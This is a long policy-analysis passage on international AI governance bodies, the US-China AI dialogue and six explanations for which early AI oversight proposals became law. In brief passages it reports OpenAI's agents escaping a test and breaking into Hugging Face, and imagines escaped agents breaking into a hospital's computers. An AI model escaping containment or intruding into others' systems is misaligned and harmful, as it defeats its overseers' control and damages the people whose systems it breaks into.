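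In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. He sees the same trend in official definitions since 2019, when the OECD's still included "human-defined objectives". His concern is reasonable, since lawmakers copy definitions, as the EU did with the OECD's. But he concedes that in one passage the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm.

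### How one assessment became several

Canada and France wanted a single "global point of reference". There are now several, partly because each new body filled a gap in an earlier one. The Global Partnership admitted only countries that endorsed the OECD's principles, so China was not a member. The partnership also had no quick way to assess a technology that suddenly became important after ChatGPT. The Bletchley countries, which included China, got a fast report on dangerous capabilities, but developing countries had little part in choosing the report's subject, and many cared more about access to AI and its effect on their economies. The UN panel gave them a body whose members every country could vote on, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, opposed their appointment.

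The earlier bodies stayed open as new ones appeared because they had different sponsors, each of which would have lost influence in a merger. The OECD and the Global Partnership were easier to combine because they already shared a secretariat and many members.

Several assessments may be better than one if governments can block any of them. When American support for the Safety Report weakened, the UN panel was already in preparation. Agreement between separate groups of scientists can also make a finding more convincing, but Bengio led the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and was a founding co-chair of the Global Partnership's group on responsible AI. Their shared warnings are therefore not fully independent evidence.

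### Summits and shared tests

The UN also organises a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and campaigners meet for up to two days a year. The UN scheduled the first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva and the second for May 2027 in New York. Each meeting produces only a summary by its co-chairs, but in 2027 they must also seek agreement on priorities for international governance. The General Assembly may then decide whether the Dialogue and the scientific panel should continue.

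Governments had been meeting outside the UN since Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of possible "catastrophic" harm from advanced AI. The main result of the Seoul summit in May 2024 was a promise by companies to set limits on risk. France, which hosted the Paris summit in February 2025, put more weight on investment and public benefits. About 60 countries signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. That declaration dealt largely with sharing AI's benefits and relied on voluntary action. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in 2027.

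The organisers called the Bletchley meeting a "safety" summit, the Paris one an "action" summit and the Indian one an "impact" summit. As more countries attended, the organisers asked for less on safety. Greenspon (2020), in *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems*, had described this trade-off between how many states join an agreement and how much it requires of them.

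A smaller group has done more technical work. At Seoul, governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes, and that November nine countries and the EU, but not China, started a network in San Francisco. In joint exercises, several institutes test the same model and compare their results. Small choices, such as how many attempts a model gets at a task, can change its score, so without these comparisons a company could quote whichever government's result was most favorable.

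In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. It dropped "safety" from its name, as the American and British institutes had done, but the new name describes its work more accurately. The network has no power to obtain models, and Britain's membership did not prevent the White House from interrupting British testing in September 2026.

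### A line between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States have meanwhile begun to deal with each other directly. Their officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on 25 September 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had ended a two-day summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

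*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of a dialogue on AI. The accounts nearly match, though the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two countries would speed up work on military crisis communications.

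If an American company's agents escaped a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and then broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government. American officials could send a quick message to explain what had happened and help the hospital stop the agents. But they would have to know about the escape themselves, and the Chinese officials would have to believe them.

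The governments have published few of the details needed to make such a message routine. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant one or what each side would have to report. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public still did not know in mid-November who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

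Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. Neither government has explained what these are. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

### Inspectors or advisers?

All the global bodies depend on what companies and governments choose to reveal. The UN panel reviews existing research, so it cannot examine a model that a company is still training in secret. Supporters of an international inspectorate argue that voluntary disclosure is not enough when competition gives companies and governments a reason to hide bad news. A country might also accept limits on its own AI companies if it could check that its rivals were keeping to the same limits.

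In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, with power to inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers were following safety standards. States declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and its inspectors measure it, check seals and cameras, and look for anything missing. Most countries agreed to this under a 1968 treaty that promised them help with civil nuclear power.

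AI inspectors could begin with chips, which come from a few manufacturers and fill large data centres that are hard to hide. But from the outside, a computer training a dangerous model may look the same as one answering customers' questions. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to see detailed records of the computer's work, which might contain commercial or military secrets. Someone could also copy a finished model and run it at a site the inspectors had never visited.

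Erdélyi and Goldsmith expected governments to refuse such intrusion at first, and the record so far supports them. States created the UN panel only after ruling out military subjects and recommendations, and the United States still voted against appointing its members. In Geneva, governments have discussed autonomous weapons for twelve years without agreeing to any binding limit. Greenspon, who studied eleven earlier international arrangements, concluded that to succeed, one for AI would have to offer its members real benefits as well as enforce its rules. Access to advanced chips might be the most attractive benefit, but the United States is using its control over them to hold China back.

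Governments have, however, accepted outside inspection when they could see what they would gain. The United States, Russia and China all joined the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into private chemical plants but offered members confidence that rivals had given up these weapons. The EU's 27 members have also given the AI Office power to test the models of foreign companies that sell in the EU, which offered them control over a shared market.

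For now, advice and incident reports are the most that the United States and China are likely to accept, and they are worth having if they lead to stronger measures. The Cold War is only a partly encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to inspections of each other's missile bases until 1987.

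## What determined which ideas survived

There are six explanations for why some early ideas about AI oversight became law while others made no progress. The first concerns whether disasters produce new rules, an old question in political science. The hotline between Washington and Moscow followed a crisis, and Musk told the US governors in 2017 that regulatory agencies usually do too. The other five concern the burden on powerful companies and states, the fit with existing law, the difficulty of defining and testing what a rule covers, the people who take an idea into government, and rivalry between countries.

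### Kingdon's policy windows

In a 1984 book, the American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of why governments take up an idea when they do. He described three largely separate "streams" of activity, as summarised in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). In one, problems compete for officials' attention. In another, specialists work on solutions, sometimes years before anybody wants them. In the political stream, elections, interest groups and the national mood change what politicians will accept. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens for a short time, and somebody with a proposal ready can get it adopted.

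The AI safety institutes of 2023 fit this account well. Whittlestone and Clark had already published their proposal, ChatGPT had made the problem visible, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety.

The chance to pass a law can also be lost. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, describes the pressure on the AI Act's negotiators in December 2023. Spain was about to hand the presidency of the EU's Council to Belgium, and some feared that the Belgians would shelve the law after three years of work. The negotiators settled on a compromise that left many of them unsatisfied.

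Kingdon's theory is hard to disprove because almost any success looks afterwards like three streams meeting. The six explanations are more specific about what opens a policy window and which ideas succeed when it opens.

### Six explanations

The cost explanation starts from the fact that a rule can benefit the public overall while each company it affects has far more at stake than any one person. If a rule cost ten companies $10 million each and saved 100 million people $2 each, for example, the public would gain twice what the companies lost. *Good governance as a response to discontents?* draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who developed this kind of argument, to warn that business interests can capture public forums on AI because they are better organised and have more money. In its strongest form, the explanation is that ideas survive only if they let powerful companies and states carry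 on much as before. Wachter comes close to this view, arguing that lobbying by large technology companies and national governments watered down much of the EU AI Act, leaving companies to certify themselves under weak supervision.

Thomas Birkland, who did much of the research on disasters, compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. He defined a potential focusing event as sudden and fairly rare, harmful or revealing of possible future harm, limited to a particular place or group, and known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress ended a long deadlock by passing the Oil Pollution Act the following year. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the example of the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon, which led to the creation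 of the Federal Aviation Administration. On this view, good proposals are adopted only after a disaster.

But many disasters don't lead to new policy. School shootings get enormous attention in the United States but seldom change policy, according to DeLeo and colleagues, because opposing sides fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem. They also cite research suggesting that a single event is rarely enough, and that opportunities for new policy arise as experience of a problem builds up.

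A third possibility is that governments mostly do what their existing powers and procedures allow. Officials can add a duty to a product safety law, or a team to an agency, much more easily than they can create a new kind of institution. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, studied 63 documents on AI strategy that the US government selected from 2016 to 2020. He found that broad statements about ethics often failed to become specific policies, and suggests this was partly because agencies interpreted them through their usual norms and instruments.

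Schiff also thinks an idea does better if people believe it is technically feasible. Privacy may have attracted more concrete proposals than inequality because engineers could offer fixes for it. This supports a separate explanation, that regulators need something they can define and a way to test whether it complies. The AI100 panel made the same argument against general AI regulation in 2016, when it complained that "AI" had no clear definition.

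Kingdon used "policy entrepreneurs" for people who spend years promoting a proposal and are ready when a political opportunity arises. Scott Wiener, who rewrote his vetoed California bill and got the new version passed, is a clear example. The strongest version of this explanation is that many ideas are good enough to pass, and the ones that become law have a persistent advocate in or close to government.

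Finally, governments may accept only rules that help them compete, or that burden their rivals just as much. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, Schiff (2026) attributes the weakness of international AI institutions to national economic interests and military competition. He finds that the purely advisory model of the UN's climate panel has gained the most ground, followed by shared research and then international monitoring. This order is consistent with rivalry, since monitoring requires the most from competing states.

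| Explanation | Ideas that should survive | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Those that hardly restrict powerful companies and states | A costly rule passed over their objections |
| Focusing events | Those that are ready when a shock comes | A major law without a shock, or a shock without a law |
| Existing law | Those that use familiar powers and procedures | A familiar instrument that fails while a new one succeeds |
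| Testability | Those with a clear object and a way to check it | A vague rule that passes, or a clear one that fails |
| Policy entrepreneurs | Those with persistent, well-placed supporters | A well-connected idea that goes nowhere |
| Rivalry | Those that help a country compete | A government that restricts only its own leading companies |

### What studies of lobbying can show

Several researchers have looked for evidence that AI companies shape AI regulation. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which questions officials consider. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in ten. Most worried that companies would get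 weak rules or none, while fewer worried that large companies would use strict rules to keep out competitors. In the year before the interviews, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States had more than doubled, with industry hiring 85% of them.

Even so, most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues use "capture" for cases where industry influence causes an outcome that harms the public. A count of lobbyists measures how hard companies tried to influence policy, but proving capture also requires showing that their influence led to such an outcome.

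In *AI regulation in the European Union* (2024), Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith analysed 505 submissions to a consultation that the European Commission held in 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. Every type of organisation supported some mandatory rules, which suggests that business did not simply oppose regulation. But companies and trade associations wanted laxer rules than campaigners, researchers and unions did, and the gap was wider in countries with strong AI industries. This pattern fits France's later opposition to binding rules for general-purpose models, when it wanted to protect the French AI company Mistral.

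In the United States, a company can also try to influence a regulator by sending it more technical material than anyone else can produce. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They found that, for comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and campaigners cited more research and more law. They conclude that industry probably does not capture regulators through public comments alone. They also describe a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

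The result does not clear the companies, because they also have private meetings. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a much darker view of their influence in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They searched news articles about large international AI events, identified 27 known patterns of corporate capture, and compared the methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Journalists at a summit can see speeches and sponsorship more easily than the removal of a clause from a bill, so this evidence shows the companies' methods better than it shows what those methods achieved.

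All these studies are limited because nobody knows what governments would have done without the lobbying. Comparing two proposals that had similar chances but different outcomes can provide a little evidence.

### A label for machines and a legal status for robots

In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament suggested that designers make robots recognisable as robots and that the Commission consider making some robots "electronic persons". The same politicians supported both ideas. The EU now requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI, but Parliament rejected electronic personhood in 2020.

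Cost to companies is a poor explanation for why disclosure survived and personhood did not. Disclosure can be expensive, as the experiment with chatbot sales calls showed, while personhood might have saved manufacturers money by limiting what they owed victims. One could answer that a short notice costs most companies very little, and that manufacturers may never have wanted personhood enough to fight for it. Both points are reasonable, but they are easier to make in hindsight.

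Support inside government does not explain which ideas survived either. Mady Delvaux got electronic personhood for robots through a committee and a vote of the full European Parliament, but the idea did not survive.

Existing law and testability explain much better why the labelling proposal survived and personhood did not. A notice that a customer is talking to a machine resembles other information that sellers must give, and an inspector can check it by opening a chat window. Personhood would have required new institutions and a way to decide which robots were sophisticated enough. Comparing the two proposals doesn't show which explanation matters more, because the label had both advantages. The comparison is also not quite even, because Parliament had asked only for a study of personhood.

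### Testers without a licensing agency

In 2023 Britain and the United States created institutes to test AI models, and the US Senate discussed an agency to license them. The institutes cost companies little and needed no new law. Both facts explain why governments chose them, but not why governments took so long to create them. Calo's advisory commission would have been just as harmless to companies, but nobody created anything like it in the United States for nine years. The advisory commission that British MPs proposed in 2016 was not created either.

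ChatGPT is the obvious reason for the timing, but it gave licensing the same opportunity. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) reports that senators and witnesses at the May 2023 hearing outlined ambitious plans for new regulatory bodies and licences. Sam Altman, then the industry's best-known executive, was himself asking for licensing.

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established companies often want regulation because it keeps out new competitors. If leading companies get the rules they want, as one version of the cost explanation holds, Altman's support for a licensing agency should have helped. But Congress passed nothing, and by 2025 he had changed his mind. The shock created a temporary opportunity for both a testing team and a licensing agency. A minister or president could set up the team before the opportunity passed, but only Congress could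 create the agency.

### Votes and vetoes

The legal rules for making decisions also helped determine which ideas survived. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models underlying AI products. An EU law of this kind needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the population. Blocking it takes at least four governments representing more than 35%. The three countries had about 211 million of the EU's 448 million people, or 47%, but they were one government short. They had to find an ally or compromise, and in February 2024 they joined the other 24 in endorsing the deal. In Geneva, the rules allowed Russia to remove the word "negotiate" from the decision on autonomous weapons without needing an ally.

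This comparison makes the voting rule look more powerful than it is, because the AI Act does not cover military systems. Governments would probably have resisted the Act much harder if it had. The Arms Trade Treaty is a cleaner test, because the same text failed under a consensus rule and then passed by a vote.

But a treaty adopted by vote need not bind the states that opposed it, whereas EU members have already agreed to obey laws they vote against. Rivalry therefore explains more about the outcome on weapons than the voting rule does. It gives the military powers their reason to object, and the consensus rule makes objecting easy.

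Majority voting does not guarantee a law either. The AI Liability Directive needed the same majority as the AI Act, and it failed anyway.

### Eleven proposals at three dates

The table shows the status of eleven early proposals at the end of 2019, at the end of January 2025 and in December 2026. "Abandoned" includes ideas that no government had yet taken up.

| Proposal | End of 2019 | January 2025 | December 2026 |
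|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty ban on autonomous weapons | Stalled | Stalled | Stalled |
| US public body of technical experts (Calo) | Abandoned | Transformed | Transformed |
| Certification in exchange for lighter liability (Scherer) | Abandoned | Abandoned | Abandoned |
| US approval before release (Tutt) | Abandoned | Abandoned | Stalled |
| Machines must identify themselves (Walsh) | Transformed | Transformed | Adopted |
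| Electronic personhood | Stalled | Abandoned | Abandoned |
| Published impact assessments (AI Now) | Transformed | Transformed | Transformed |
| Partnership on AI | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted |
| Google's weapons pledge | Adopted | Adopted | Abandoned |
| International panel like the climate panel | Stalled | Transformed | Transformed |
| Shared laboratory like CERN | Abandoned | Stalled | Stalled |

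Seven of the eleven verdicts changed, four of them before 2025 and three since. Early failure was a poor guide to later outcomes. Of the four ideas that looked abandoned at the end of 2019, governments had taken up three by December 2026. They had not taken up the fourth, Scherer's exchange, perhaps because it required companies to accept an agency and victims to accept weaker claims, which gave neither group much reason to campaign for it.

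Some ideas that succeeded early did not last either. Google's pledge cost the company little in 2018, when it had just decided to give up the Maven contract, but keeping the pledge meant losing more revenue as governments bought more AI for their armed forces. Google also cited global competition when it dropped the pledge, which makes this one of the best examples of both cost and rivalry affecting whether an idea survived.

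Some of the verdicts are debatable. American licensing counts as stalled because Congress has not passed it, but someone who gives more weight to officials' actions than to statutes might call it transformed.

### American licensing as a test

Licensing is the most useful case because two of the explanations, cost and rivalry, led to a clear forecast in early 2025. President Trump had just cancelled Biden's reporting rules, the leading companies did not want licensing, and the administration wanted above all to beat China. Both explanations implied that the government would not regulate models.

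In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had set off the confrontation with a letter imposing export controls, "effectively creating a licensing regime". Congress was stalled as elections approached, although members had introduced a bipartisan AI safety bill in the House. As routes to licensing, legislation and export controls had the same target and were prompted by the same alarm, but Lutnick already had a legal power he could use.

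In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration scrapped it that May, before companies had to comply, but by then lawyers had worked out how to treat a model as an export.

Mark and Scher had written in September 2025 that an agency would need new authority from Congress before it could require approval for AI models. They relied on the "major questions doctrine", under which the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorise agencies to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The episode suggests that a government in a hurry will use the powers it has and leave the legal arguments for later. It does not prove Mark and Scher wrong about the law, because Anthropic had its models back within three weeks and the order never became a general approval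 system.

Claude Mythos provided the shock. Its skill at hacking revealed the possibility of harm, which is enough to meet Birkland's definition even though nobody had died. The politics had changed too. According to Axios, David Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI policy and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. Both had helped design the administration's light approach to AI. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was worried about what Mythos could do to banks, and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, took his concerns seriously. All three of Kingdon's streams had changed within a few months.

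The cost explanation does not easily account for all this, since few rules cost a company more than losing its best products would. It also depends on companies wanting the same thing. Although Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, it contacted Bessent, a government official, when it had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models.

Rivalry with China is only a slightly better explanation. A government competing with China might well keep a dangerous model out of foreign hands. But the US government also had a programme to sell American AI abroad, and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to that government, told Axios that suddenly cutting off foreign users had made the strategy behind the programme irrelevant. If rivalry can explain both the refusal to license models in 2025 and the decision to restrict them in 2026, it does not help much in predicting either.

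The next test of the focusing-event explanation is whether Congress passes a law in response to the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By early December, there were three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but no law. It is too early to say the explanation has failed. Congress took about 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill and about 26 months to create the Federal Aviation Agency after the Grand Canyon collision. At that pace, a law prompted by the Hugging Face incident would arrive between December 2027 and September 2028. This comparison is generous to the explanation because both of those disasters did lead to laws.

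### Where each explanation works and fails

Fit with existing law best explains which of these ideas survived. It explains why disclosure rules were favored over legal personhood, why testing institutes came before a licensing agency, why American officials turned to export controls, and why the EU used its product safety rules for AI. But it doesn't explain why Scherer's exchange failed, since that combined ordinary certification with ordinary liability law, or why the AI Liability Directive failed, since that made only small changes to familiar rules of evidence.

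Focusing events explain timing better than anything else, especially in 2023 and 2026. The main exception is the EU AI Act, which the Commission proposed 19 months before ChatGPT's release, without a comparable shock to prompt it. Early American policy did not depend on accidents either. The 63 documents Schiff studied mostly discussed economic and geopolitical developments, and hardly mentioned events that drew attention to social or ethical harm.

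The burden a proposal placed on companies or public agencies explains how it was weakened better than whether it survived. Canada and the EU adopted impact assessments without giving outside researchers continuing access. California and New York kept disclosure requirements but dropped the power to stop a dangerous release, and the EU let most makers of high-risk systems assess their own systems. In each case, the missing part would have given outsiders the most control over companies or public agencies. But the EU still passed binding rules that many companies disliked, and the American export controls are an even clearer example of a burdensome policy that survived.

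Testability helped the chatbot notice survive, and it may be one reason legislators like computing thresholds. It was not essential, since lawmakers have regulated general-purpose models although nobody can measure their dangers well. It was also not enough to get an idea into law. The Asilomar principle that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm was fairly easy to test, but no law requires it for AI in general.

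Rivalry between countries largely explains why the weapons treaty stalled and why international bodies can only advise. It explains less about which ideas survived within a single country, and it does not easily explain why the United States and China agreed to report AI incidents to each other.

The influence of policy entrepreneurs is the hardest factor to judge, because nearly every proposal had one. Musk was the most famous person calling for regulation in 2017, but he had no success. Wiener succeeded only after he removed the liability rules and the ban on risky releases from his bill. Persistence seems to help more with adapting an idea to a government's limits than with changing those limits.

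### How far to trust the comparison

Eleven proposals are too few to separate the effects of six causes. If each cause is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and eleven proposals can cover at most eleven of them. The causes also tend to occur together. A proposal that fits existing law is usually cheaper for companies and easier to test, because officials and companies already know how to handle that kind of rule. The paired comparisons only partly solve this problem.

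The choice of cases is also biased. People remember Calo's commission partly because governments later created something similar, while dozens of other articles from those years proposed institutions that nobody now discusses. If we could include all those proposals, the share of ideas that came back after 2019 would probably be much lower than three out of four.

It is unclear whether the early ideas survived or were later reinvented. No document connects Tutt's proposed agency to the licensing bills of 2026, or Calo's proposed commission to the testing institutes. Officials who faced similar problems may have thought of similar answers on their own. If so, the early proposals had no influence, though existing law and focusing events could still explain why governments arrived at those answers.

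The evidence linking early proposals to later policy is also uneven. The EU cites earlier resolutions and guidelines in its legal texts, so researchers can trace the AI Act back to 2017. A letter from the commerce secretary has no such citations. European proposals may therefore seem more influential than American ones partly because their influence is better documented.
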